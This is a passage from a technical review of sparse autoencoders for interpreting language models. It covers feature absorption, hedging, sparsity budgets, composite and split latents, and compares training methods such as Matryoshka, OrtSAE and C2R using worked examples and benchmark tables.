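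Absorption can also occur without this sign. Subtracting about 0.12 of the direction for "short" from the row would silence the S latent on that word, but it would lower the row's cosine with its column only from 1 to about 0.993, too small a change to notice. If the row had the same subtraction for each of 50 words with perpendicular directions, the cosine would fall to about 0.76, close to the average for Gemma-2-9B. In TopK SAEs with a small budget, absorption can happen without any subtraction, because other latents with larger activations can keep the letter's latent out of the top k.

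*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the same point about TopK SAEs in general. A latent's decoder column can point in exactly the right direction while the latent almost never fires, because another latent usually takes its place in the top k. Across the latents in that study, how well a decoder column matched its target correlated at 0.66 with how specifically ablating the latent affected that target. A good match therefore suggests that a latent has the expected effect, but only an intervention can confirm it.

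Another approach compares two SAEs trained on the same activations. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) assign each latent an energy, the average of its squared firing strength. They then move all the energy of one SAE's latents onto the other's in the way that minimizes a total penalty. The penalty for moving energy between two latents is smaller the more they fire together. If one SAE has a clean parent and child and the other has an absorbed pair, some of the clean parent's energy should end up at the absorbing latent.

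In the clean SAE of the earlier toy model, the parent's latent fires at strength 1 on 25% of inputs and the child's on 5%, so their energies are 0.25 and 0.05. In the absorbed SAE, the parent's latent fires at strength 1 on only 20% of inputs, so its energy is 0.20. The child's latent fires at strength √2 on 5%, so its energy is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. The optimal plan sends 0.20 of the clean parent latent's energy to the parent's latent in the absorbed SAE and the remaining 0.05 to the child's. The moved fraction is therefore 0.05/0.25, or 20%, which equals the recall that the parent's latent has lost. Suvorikova and colleagues prove the general version for an isolated pair.

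They caution that the interpretation holds only for the restricted problem. A real dictionary has thousands of latents competing for the same energy. Ordinary splitting also divides a latent's energy among several others, so a fraction of 20% doesn't by itself indicate a hole. The method also needs one SAE without the hole. If both SAEs have moved "short" into its own latent, as their shared training incentive would suggest, the comparison won't detect the hole.

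### Is the probe the right standard?

The absorption rate and the SAEBench score both treat a linear probe as the ground truth about what the activation contains. But people chose the concept that the probe is trained to find, and the model may have no "starts with S" feature. It might have features only for particular words, and the probe might have found a direction that lies close to many of them. In that case, the S latent should stay off at "short", because there is no "starts with S" feature to detect.

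The probe's success on words held out of its training is evidence against the idea that each word carries its spelling in an unrelated direction. If that were true, a probe fitted to "snake" and "stone" could not classify an unseen "short". The SAE also provides evidence, because it is trained without the labels and still usually learns a latent that matches the letter's probe noticeably better than the others do.

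Ablation goes further because it tests what the model uses. The two ablations at "short" showed that the model's answer depended on the probe's direction, regardless of how that direction is best described.

An editing experiment by Chanin and colleagues supports the same conclusion for more words. They switched off the latent for a token's true first letter, set the latent for a random other letter to its usual strength and checked whether the model now named the new letter. In layers 7 to 9 of Gemma-2-2B, edits with the best SAEs shifted the answer substantially on average, so these latents influence it. But the edit succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain some of the failures, since switching off the S latent can't remove information about the S that another latent adds, but Chanin and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

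None of this shows that the model has exactly one feature per letter. In his 2026 audit, Chanin acknowledges that "is letter L" may be "capital L or lower-case L" inside the model. The k-sparse step is meant to handle such combinations, but it only adds a latent that raises F1 by at least 0.03. If the model divided the letter into a hundred equally common pieces, each further piece would raise F1 by less than 0.02, so all but the first would look like absorbing latents.

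Ablation also answers the objection only for the task in the prompt. The prompts for the letter test give several examples of naming first letters and then ask for another, so they may lead the model to rely on a direction that it does not use on ordinary text. That may not matter for a classifier of first letters, but it matters more for a concept such as deception, where one would want the latent to fire on ordinary text that doesn't ask about deception.

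## Other reasons why a latent misses cases

Absorption accounted for an average of only 19% of the misses in Zhang and colleagues' first-letter experiments. The other causes need different and sometimes opposite remedies. For example, making an SAE narrower tends to reduce absorption but worsens feature hedging.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a latent for the child feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs that have no latent to spare for it. They trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial data with two perpendicular features, *x* and *y*, each of length 1. Feature *x* was present on 25% of inputs, and four runs differed in how *y* depended on it:

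| Relation | *y* present when *x* is | *y* present when *x* is not | What the latent learned |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | *x* |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | *x* plus some *y* |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | *x* plus some *y*, or only *x* under a stronger L1 penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | *x* minus some *y* |

In the hierarchical run, the latent's cosine with *y* was about a quarter of its cosine with *x*, in both the encoder row and the decoder column. Squared error explains the mixture. Suppose the row and the column both point along *x* + t*y*, scaled to length 1. The squared error is then t²/(1 + t²) when *x* is alone and (1 − t)²/(1 + t²) when both features are present. These inputs make up 20% and 5% of the data, so the average error is

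[0.20t² + 0.05(1 − t)²] / (1 + t²).

A clean latent (t = 0) has an average error of 0.050, all of it from inputs that contain *y*. The minimum is 0.038, at t ≈ 0.24, which agrees with the measured quarter. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but it plots the loss for similar pairs, and the minimum there is also between *x* and *x* + *y*. Near t = 0, mixing in *y* reduces the error in proportion to t but adds error on inputs with *x* alone only in proportion to t², so a small mixture always lowers the average error.

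A stronger L1 penalty doesn't fix this. Because *y* never occurs without *x*, a latent that leans towards *y* fires on exactly the same inputs as a clean one, though somewhat more strongly on some of them. Near t = 0, mixing lowers the squared error at a rate of 0.10 and raises the average L1 norm at a rate of 0.05, so λ would have to exceed 2 to prevent it. But a clean latent has a total loss of 0.05 + 0.25λ, which is higher than the 0.30 loss of an SAE whose latent never fires once λ exceeds 1.

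The penalty can prevent this mixing when *y* also occurs alone, because leaning towards *y* then makes the latent fire on more inputs. In the run with positive correlation, the mixing appeared with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1. With negative correlation, a stronger penalty didn't prevent it, because leaning away from *y* never makes the latent fire on more inputs. An SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly in both correlated cases, even with the weak penalty, so correlation alone didn't cause the mixing in these runs. With hierarchical features, adding a second latent leads to absorption instead.

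In the independent run, the latent learned *x* correctly, but the decoder's offset, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction, contained 0.2*y*. Because *y* is present on 20% of inputs, 0.2*y* is the constant estimate with the lowest squared error. The reconstruction can therefore contain a trace of a concept that no latent represents.

Hedging can make a latent miss cases by weakening its response to some of them. At t = 0.24, the latent fires at 0.97 when the parent is alone and at 1.20 when the child is also present, so a threshold between the two would miss the cases where the parent appears alone. Under partial absorption, the parent's latent instead fires *less* when the child is present. Hedging is easier to confuse with absorption when the two features are negatively correlated, because the latent then fires more weakly on inputs that contain both. The latent's decoder column distinguishes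 the two causes, since it contains a negative amount of the second feature under hedging and none of it under absorption.

Absorption arises because it lowers the sparsity penalty, and hedging because it lowers the reconstruction error. Absorption changes the parent's encoder row and the child's decoder column, whereas hedging changes a single latent's encoder row and decoder column in roughly the same way. Hedging needs only correlation between features, not a hierarchy.

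### Measuring hedging by adding latents

In a language model, nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and colleagues look for the change that extra latents should cause. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should draw this part out. Their measure, the hedging degree, has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy with 64 additional latents, and train both versions on another 250 million tokens.
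3. For each old latent, subtract its decoder column in the unextended SAE from its column in the extended one, and measure how much of the difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new columns.
4. Subtract the amount that lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions, and average over the old latents.

The one-latent example shows what the third step detects. The hedged column is about 0.97*x* + 0.23*y*. If a second latent is added and full absorption follows, the old column becomes *x* and the new one is (*x* + *y*)/√2. The old column has then changed by 0.03*x* − 0.23*y*, and the projection of this change onto the new column has length 0.14.

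The fourth step is necessary because even a random change would lie partly in the space spanned by 64 random directions. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so that part would have about √(64/2,304), or a sixth, of the change's length.

The measure uses decoder columns because absorption by a new child should leave the parent's column unchanged. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues tested widths from 128 to 65,536. The hedging degree was especially high in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and fell as width increased, but no SAE reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the choice of layer made little difference.

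In one case study, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it came to fire on links to CSS files, which set the styling of web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Since "rel" also appears in other kinds of link, the old latent looks like a parent that had contained some of its child.

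The trend with width is good evidence for hedging, but the failure to reach zero is weaker evidence. Random directions may be too low a baseline, because ordinary drift during training probably favours directions in which activations vary a lot, and trained latents tend to lie in those directions too. The argument about absorption also considers only new latents that are children of old ones. If a new latent became a general "animal" latent, an old "dog" latent that had carried the animal direction might lose it, and the measure would count this as hedging. The hedging degree also depends on the choice to add 64 latents. Adding more, up to about 250, raised it for the same SAE.

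### A budget that is too small or too large

An SAE can have enough latents but allow too few of them to fire. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on artificial data with five features, an average of two present per input. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE recovered all five features with an L0 of 2, but with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each included some of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, these latents included a negative amount of the first feature, and when there was no correlation, they included none of it.

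A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average:

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---:|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features |
| 11 | All 50 features recovered |
| 18 | Many latents correct, others mixed |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88, so training at this L0 moves the SAE away from the true features. Plotting reconstruction error against L0, the usual way to compare SAE designs, would also rank the SAE built from the true features below the trained one.

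Raising an L0 that started too low doesn't fully correct the latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 gave the correct features.

Their proof that mixing lowers the error when the budget is low also shows how close this fault is to absorption. In the proof's example, *x* occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with *y* on another 40%, *y* never occurs alone, and only one latent may fire on each input. Clean latents for *x* and *y* give an average error of 0.4. Replacing the latent for *x* with a mixture of 0.6*x* and 0.4*y*, scaled to length 1, lowers the error to 0.154.

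But the example holds the second latent at *y*. If that latent can also change, a better solution is the absorbed pair, which keeps *x*, turns *y* into (*x* + *y*)/√2, and brings the error to zero. So for nested features, too small a budget can produce absorption. It also mixes features that are only correlated.

Hedging degree isn't well suited to detecting this second kind of mixing. Chanin and colleagues found that L0, over a range of about 5 to 200, affected hedging degree much less than width did. But adding latents to a BatchTopK SAE doesn't let more of them fire, so mixing caused by a low L0 may remain afterward.

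Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different test, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns. Columns overlap more when many of them contain parts of the same features. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also worked best near that value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

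An L0 of 200 won't suit every SAE. In the Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the test mainly for excluding values that are clearly wrong. First-letter latents in Gemma Scope had their best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 100, though on a different task and in SAEs of a different design. The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best results came at an L0 near 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features present in an input. Even then, the latents contained traces of the features that had no latent of their own.

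It is also uncertain how much correlation matters in a realistic setting. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) varied the strength of random correlations in artificial data that also had superposition and hierarchy, at an L0 of 25. The effect was smaller than that of varying superposition, probably because superposition and hierarchy overshadowed it.

### Composite latents

An SAE can combine two features that often occur together into one latent, even if neither implies the other. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". If an SAE has all three, the "red triangle" latent can fire alone on a red triangle, so the "red" and "triangle" latents both miss it. The eight-latent run in *Broken Latents* produced this pattern from independent features.

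Every red triangle is red, so the incentive is the same as in absorption. The two cases differ in whether the model represents anything specific to the combination. The "short" latent contained a great deal besides the letter S. A purely composite latent's decoder column is just the sum of two other features, so subtracting the directions for "red" and "triangle" should leave almost nothing.

Composite latents may be common. Martin-Linares and Ling cite analyses in which many SAE latents are close to sparse mixtures of a smaller set of more basic directions. The basic directions may not be the model's own features, however, since a mixture can be a convenient description of something the model represents as a unit.

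Some mixed latents combine related meanings instead of standing for a conjunction. In an SAE with about 4,000 latents for an embedding model, Peng and colleagues found a latent that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A much wider SAE had separate latents for these meanings and another for change in general. Many texts that activated this general "change" latent didn't activate the narrow SAE's latent. Someone who had labelled the narrow SAE's latent "change" would count these texts as misses only because the label was too broad.

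### Splitting and the return of a general latent

Harmless splitting also lowers the recall of any one latent, as with the separate latents for "l" and "L". The boundary with absorption is less clear in a case that Peng and colleagues followed across widths. They looked for latents that respond to text with the prefix "a", and measured recall separately for longer prefixes:

| Prefix | Recall, 512 latents | Recall, 2,048 latents | Recall, 131,072 latents |
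|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ah | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ab | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| ap | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| as | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

Peng and colleagues call the middle column splitting, because "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own latents there. But it also looks like absorption. Measured against the columns of the widest SAE, the general latent's column is still mostly "a" (a weight of 0.92, with 0.10 for "ah"), and the columns for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contain "a" with a weight of about 0.35. Whether to call this splitting or absorption depends on whether one labels the general latent by its column or by where it fires.

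The recovery in the last column coincides with a larger budget as well as greater width. The first two SAEs had a budget of 32 active latents, and the widest had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the larger budget, the dip disappeared. This suggests that a tight budget caused the holes, and weakens the case that greater width by itself restores general latents.

### Thresholds and missing latents

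A latent may have the right row and column but a threshold too high for weak cases. A BatchTopK SAE, unlike a JumpReLU one, has a single threshold for all its latents. If that threshold is 1, a latent whose concept usually has a strength of 0.8 will miss most cases, while another latent may fire on noise.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this in a BatchTopK SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 750. Most projections of the training activations onto the decoder columns were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of large projections had appeared. They suspect that the budget was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs did better on sparse probing at high L0, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

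Lowering one latent's threshold is a simple but inconclusive check. If recall recovers with little loss of precision, the threshold probably caused the misses. But the letter latents in small-budget TopK SAEs also had positive values on most absorbed tokens, so a lower threshold might make those latents fire on these tokens too. One must still check whether another latent supplies the concept.

If the SAE has no latent for the concept, changing the threshold won't help. In that case, unlike in absorption, the reconstruction should lack most of the concept on the missed tokens, though traces may remain in the decoder's offset or in hedged latents.

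A researcher can therefore first use a probe to confirm that the activation contains the concept, then compare the activation with the reconstruction along the probe's direction. If the concept is missing from the reconstruction, a threshold, a tight budget or a missing latent may be the cause. If it is there, the next step is to find the latents that supply it, inspect their columns and repeat the pair of ablations that Chanin and colleagues ran on "short".

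The table combines measured results with what the mechanisms imply. Several causes can affect the same latent.

| Cause | Encoder row and decoder column | More width | Higher L0 | Test that separates it from absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absorption | Parent's row may subtract the child; parent's column stays clean; child's column includes the parent | Usually worse | Usually better | For comparison: ablating a specific latent changes the answer, but not once the probe's direction is removed from it |
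| Feature hedging | One latent's row and column contain a similar mixture | Better | Little measured effect | Add latents and continue training: the old column loses part of the new features |
| L0 too low | Many columns contain parts of correlated features, some negative | Not a cure; the right L0 rises | Better up to the right value, then worse | Retrain with a higher L0: the latent's own column becomes cleaner, whereas an absorbed parent's column was clean already |
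| Composite latent | Column is a sum of features with nothing of its own | Probably worse if latents are spare | Probably better | Subtract the component features: almost nothing remains |
| Harmless splitting | Each row and column fits a narrower concept | Often more splitting | Less splitting in the "a" example | Combine the latents: recall returns, and each has an accurate narrower label |
| Threshold too high | Both can be correct | No direct effect | Better if thresholds fall | Lower the threshold: recall returns, and no other latent had supplied the concept |
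| No latent for the concept | No good match | Better if a new latent learns it | No direct cure | Check the reconstruction: most of the concept is missing |

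## Training methods meant to restore the missed cases

Absorption increases as an SAE gets wider and decreases as its L0 rises, but narrowing an SAE or raising its L0 can cause other problems. Narrow SAEs hedge, and Chanin and colleagues conclude that narrowing an SAE merely exchanges one fault for the other. At a very high L0, the latent for a first letter also fires on many words that start with other letters. A moderate L0 doesn't remove absorption either. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and these still had an absorption score of about 0.19.

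Absorption requires three conditions: the loss falls when one latent fires in place of two, the child latent's decoder column can take on the parent's direction, and the parent latent can stay off while its concept is present. Each training method below acts on at least one of these conditions. The scores come from the first-letter test in SAEBench, where lower is better. They are comparable only within one paper because L0, layer and training data differ between papers.

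### Nested reconstructions

The best-tested change is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require several reconstructions of every activation, each from a longer initial stretch of the list:

L = Σ ‖a − â_m‖², summed over the sizes m in M

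â_m is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents only. The formula omits an auxiliary term that keeps latents from dying. In the main experiment, M contains five sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder and sparsity budget are those of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, so each latent has one activation value per token, and each level adds up the active latents among its first *m*.

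The two-feature model shows what this does to a hole. The following calculation is not in the paper. As before, the parent *x* is present on 25% of inputs and the child *y* on 5%, always with the parent. The inner level contains only the parent's latent, and the outer level contains both. When both features are present, the inner level writes (1 − δ)x where it should write x + y, so its squared error is

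δ² + 1.

The 1 comes from the child's direction, which the inner level has no latent for, and the δ² comes from the hole. In an ordinary SAE, the child's latent would fill the hole without adding to the loss. It still fills the hole in the outer level, but the inner level doesn't include it. Averaged over all inputs, the inner error is 0.05 without absorption and 0.10 with full absorption.

An L1 penalty still favours absorption at both levels. With unit-length decoder columns, full absorption lowers the sum of the two penalties by about 0.08λ. At λ = 0.1 this saving is 0.008, far less than the extra error of 0.05, and full absorption gives a lower loss than no absorption only when λ exceeds about 0.63. A little absorption does lower the loss, because the extra error grows with δ² while the saving grows with δ. At λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest at δ ≈ 0.1, compared with δ = 1 in an ordinary SAE.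 The nested loss should therefore make the holes smaller but not remove them.

The parent's latent must also come before the child's. The loss is lower in this order because a common feature removes more error from a small level than a rare one does. The inner error is 0.05 with only the parent's latent, compared with 0.20 with only a latent that fires for the child and writes x + y.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. In the ordinary SAE, a parent feature's latent stopped firing when a child feature was present. In the Matryoshka SAE it kept firing, and the decoder columns matched the true features with little overlap. The comparison somewhat favored the Matryoshka SAE. The paper lists as specific to that SAE a control that adjusted the sparsity penalty to reach the true average number of active features, about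 1.23. Nobody knows the true average for a language model.

They then looked at a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and also a latent for female names that still fired on both. A remedy should keep the general latent intact alongside the specific ones, as happened here, but this is a single, selected example.

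The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens. The baselines had the same training data in the same order and the same hyperparameters. At an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

When Bussmann and colleagues fed either SAE's reconstructions back into the model, it predicted about equally well, especially at larger L0. Training took about 50% longer. Absorption stayed low as they widened the SAE from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the other designs often did worse on this and other tests as they got wider.

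The nested loss protects a parent only from children in later groups. If a parent and its child are both among the first 2,048 latents, they appear together in all five reconstructions, so the incentive to merge them is the same as in an ordinary SAE. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch, which would sometimes separate any two latents, but fixed sizes did slightly better on their evaluations.

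### Weighting the levels against hedging

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they are subject to hedging, in which a single latent mixes correlated features. In the example above, the inner level has one latent for two nested features, and its reconstruction error is lower if that latent points partly towards the child feature. The inner error that penalizes holes therefore also rewards mixing the two features.

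Chanin and colleagues noticed that the two faults push the parent's encoder row in opposite directions. Absorption subtracts some of the child's direction from it, and hedging adds some. They therefore gave each level its own weight β_m:

L = Σ β_m (‖a − â_m‖² + λS_m)

S_m is the sparsity penalty on the first *m* latents, which is absent in a BatchTopK SAE. If every weight is 1, the loss is the standard Matryoshka loss. If every weight except the outermost is zero, it is the loss of an ordinary SAE. An SAE trained with weights between these two settings is called a balance Matryoshka SAE.

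One experiment used artificial data in which a parent feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of three child features was present on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The SAE's inner level had one latent. When the weight on the inner loss was zero, the parent's encoder row contained negative amounts of all three children. When the inner loss alone shaped the first latent, which corresponds to an infinite weight, the amounts were positive. At a weight of 0.25, the negative and positive effects roughly cancelled, and the SAE learned an almost perfect representation.

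For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, with an L0 of 40 and ten random seeds per setting. They fixed the outermost level's weight at 1 and made each other level's weight a constant multiple of the next one out. With a multiplier of 0.75, the innermost level has a weight of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This multiplier gave better results than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on three measures: sparse probing, the number of latents needed per letter, and targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether ablating the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier. The absorption score was still good with this multiplier.

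Higher multipliers did better, however, on spurious correlation removal. In this test, researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example with profession and gender linked, and ablate the latents for the unwanted signal. Chanin and colleagues say they don't fully understand the result, since the test should measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation.

They also show that one weight can't always balance every case. The one-latent example suggests why. The best mixture there depends on the child's share of the parent's occurrences. If the share is 5%, the latent leans towards the child by 0.05; at 20% it leans by 0.24, and at 50% by 0.62. But in the two-feature proof, full absorption is optimal however rare the child is. A weight that makes the two effects cancel for one child will probably leave too much of one or the other for a child with a different frequency. Chanin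 and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, which they leave to future work.

### Making the encoder and decoder agree

In a tied SAE, each latent's encoder row equals its decoder column. The two-feature proof depends on a mismatch between them, so tying the weights seems like a direct way to prevent absorption.

Tying each latent's encoder row to its decoder column blocks one way of making a hole. If the parent's latent uses *x* for both, it computes x·x = 1 when the parent is alone and x·(x + y) = 1 when the child is also present, so no offset or threshold can turn it off in one case and leave it on in the other. The latent could instead use (x − y)/√2, which gives zero when both are present. But its decoder column would then also be (x − y)/√2, and the reconstruction of the parent alone would have a squared error of ½.

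This argument covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent's firing depends only on its own value. In a TopK SAE, it also depends on the values of the other latents. If the child's column is (x + y)/√2, then on an input with both features the child's latent computes √2 and the parent's computes 1. If the budget has room for only one of them, the child's latent fires and the parent's does not, even though every row equals its column. Most of the holes that Zhang and colleagues examined in small-budget TopK SAEs arose this way.

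Tying doesn't prevent hedging either, because hedging changes the encoder row and the decoder column alike. It also removes the encoder's freedom to discount interference for every latent, although only some latents have holes to correct.

### Pushing decoder columns apart

An absorbing latent's column contains part of the parent's direction, so it overlaps with the parent's column. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalize such overlap. For each latent, they find the other latent whose decoder column is most similar, square the cosine between the two columns and average over all latents:

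L = ‖a − â‖² + γ · average of (max_j cos(d_i, d_j))²

The d's are decoder columns, γ is 0.25, and the SAE is otherwise an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents would be slow, so Korznikov and colleagues shuffle the latents into eight groups at each step and compare them only within groups. Any two latents are therefore compared in about one step out of eight.

In the two-feature model, a clean pair has a cosine of zero and full absorption gives 0.71, which the penalty would strongly discourage. The overlap on real tokens can be much smaller. In Gemma, the column of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, which is about 0.014 when squared. The penalty also applies only to the nearest neighbour, which for a "short" latent may well be a latent for a related word rather than the one for S. But the penalty reduced the average cosine between nearest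 neighbours in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B from 0.354 to 0.112, and an overlap of 0.12 is no longer small compared with that lower average.

At an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report these results for layer 20 of two models:

| | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | 0.220 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | 84.3% | 83.6% | 81.1% |
| Absorption, Llama-3-8B | 0.148 | 0.070 | 0.022 |
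| Variance explained, Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

OrtSAE's penalty cuts absorption by more than half and lowers explained variance by less than one percentage point. The Matryoshka SAE cuts absorption much further but lowers explained variance by three to five points. For layer 12 of Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues report that OrtSAE reduces absorption by 65%, or 0.17, which implies a fall from about 0.26 to 0.09. In their appendix on the number of groups, however, OrtSAE's absorption is about 0.15 to 0.20 at the same L0, which would make the reduction closer to half.

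The OrtSAE paper also rebuilt the columns of BatchTopK SAE latents from OrtSAE columns. The column for a latent that fires only on "Queen" was close to the sum of the columns for two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royal concepts. The OrtSAE had therefore separated the general direction from the specific one. Showing that a hole has closed would also require checking that the royalty latent now fires on "Queen".

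The method assumes that the correct columns are nearly perpendicular. But features in superposition overlap, and related concepts may share part of their directions inside the model. The penalty pushes these directions apart too. It may also leave some latents unused. When Jin and colleagues trained their own OrtSAE, 4.6% of its latents were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK.

### A penalty computed across the batch

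Jin and colleagues blame absorption on penalties that treat each input separately. On a single input, one active latent is always cheaper than two. Over a batch of inputs, one can instead ask how consistently each latent represents its feature. Their method, C2R, takes each latent *i* and its nearest neighbour *j*, as OrtSAE does, and adds

ρ² (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖)

to the loss, averaged over latents. Z_i is the list of latent *i*'s firing strengths across the batch, ‖Z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and ρ is the cosine between the two decoder columns, or zero if that is negative.

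A batch of 100 inputs from the two-feature model, 20 with the parent alone and 5 with both features, illustrates the effect. The values below are calculated for this example and don't come from the paper.

| | No absorption | δ = ⅓ | Full absorption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L1 penalty | 30.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| ‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖ | 7.24 | 7.07 | 7.63 |
| ρ² | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| ρ² (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖) | 0 | 0.71 | 3.82 |

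The L1 penalty falls as absorption increases. The sum of the norms is higher under full absorption than under none, as intended, but it is lowest at δ = ⅓, so using it alone would favor partial absorption. The weight ρ² corrects this because it is zero only when the columns don't overlap. For clean, perpendicular features, this makes the undistorted solution the best one.

Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of norms rises with absorption only when absorption exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much stronger the parent's activity is than the child's over the batch. In one of their SAEs, 88.1% of the absorbing pairs met this condition. The median ratio between the parent's and child's sums of squared activations was about 82, which puts the threshold at δ ≈ 0.10.

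Their experiments are also the broadest comparison of the methods so far, since they retrained the rivals themselves, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100:

| Absorption score | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | C2R | Matryoshka |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 (five runs) | 0.191 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
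| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

In the paper's own tables, the Matryoshka SAE has lower absorption than C2R everywhere except on Qwen3-8B, where even the ordinary SAE has almost no measured absorption, although the text twice describes C2R as the best of these methods on absorption. In the first row, C2R and OrtSAE differ by less than the uncertainty of either (about ±0.02), while the Matryoshka SAE is clearly below both. Korznikov and colleagues found the same order, so two groups promoting competing methods have confirmed the Matryoshka SAE's advantage on this test.

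The argument for C2R depends on how well it reconstructs activations. Jin and colleagues measured this with a score that reaches 1 when replacing the original activation with the reconstruction leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. C2R scored 0.963, BatchTopK 0.962 and Matryoshka 0.960. The Matryoshka SAE scored lowest, but the difference is small enough that many users might accept it in exchange for half the absorption.

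C2R can also be added to other SAE designs. It lowered absorption from 0.268 to 0.075 in a TopK SAE, but only from 0.061 to 0.052 in OrtSAE. The second difference is within the noise, which suggests that the C2R and OrtSAE penalties have much the same effect. The strength of the C2R penalty needs tuning, since doubling it from the chosen value reduced absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but damaged reconstruction. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

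### Links between latents, and latents chosen in turn

Other designs build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE whose top-level latents also route to more specific ones. If a specific latent can contribute only when its top-level latent is active, the top-level latent can't miss cases where the specific one contributes, at least for the pairs that the SAE has linked. Dorrell's theory excludes such nesting from an L1-optimal dictionary, so the architecture has to impose it despite the sparsity penalty.

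A router could satisfy this rule without representing anything itself, so the training loss also penalizes the error when reconstructing from the top level alone, much like the inner level of a Matryoshka SAE. Another term pushes each top-level latent's encoder row to be perpendicular to the decoder columns of the others. This term is meant to discourage redundant latents, such as several for "dog", and it also greatly reduced the number of latents that never fire.

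That last term would not by itself detect absorption. In the two-feature proof, the parent's row is x − δy and the child's column is y + δx, so their dot product is δ − δ = 0 for every δ. The child's row and the parent's column are also perpendicular, so an absorbed pair satisfies the constraint just as a clean pair does. OrtSAE compares columns with each other, and the dot product of the parent's and child's columns is δ.

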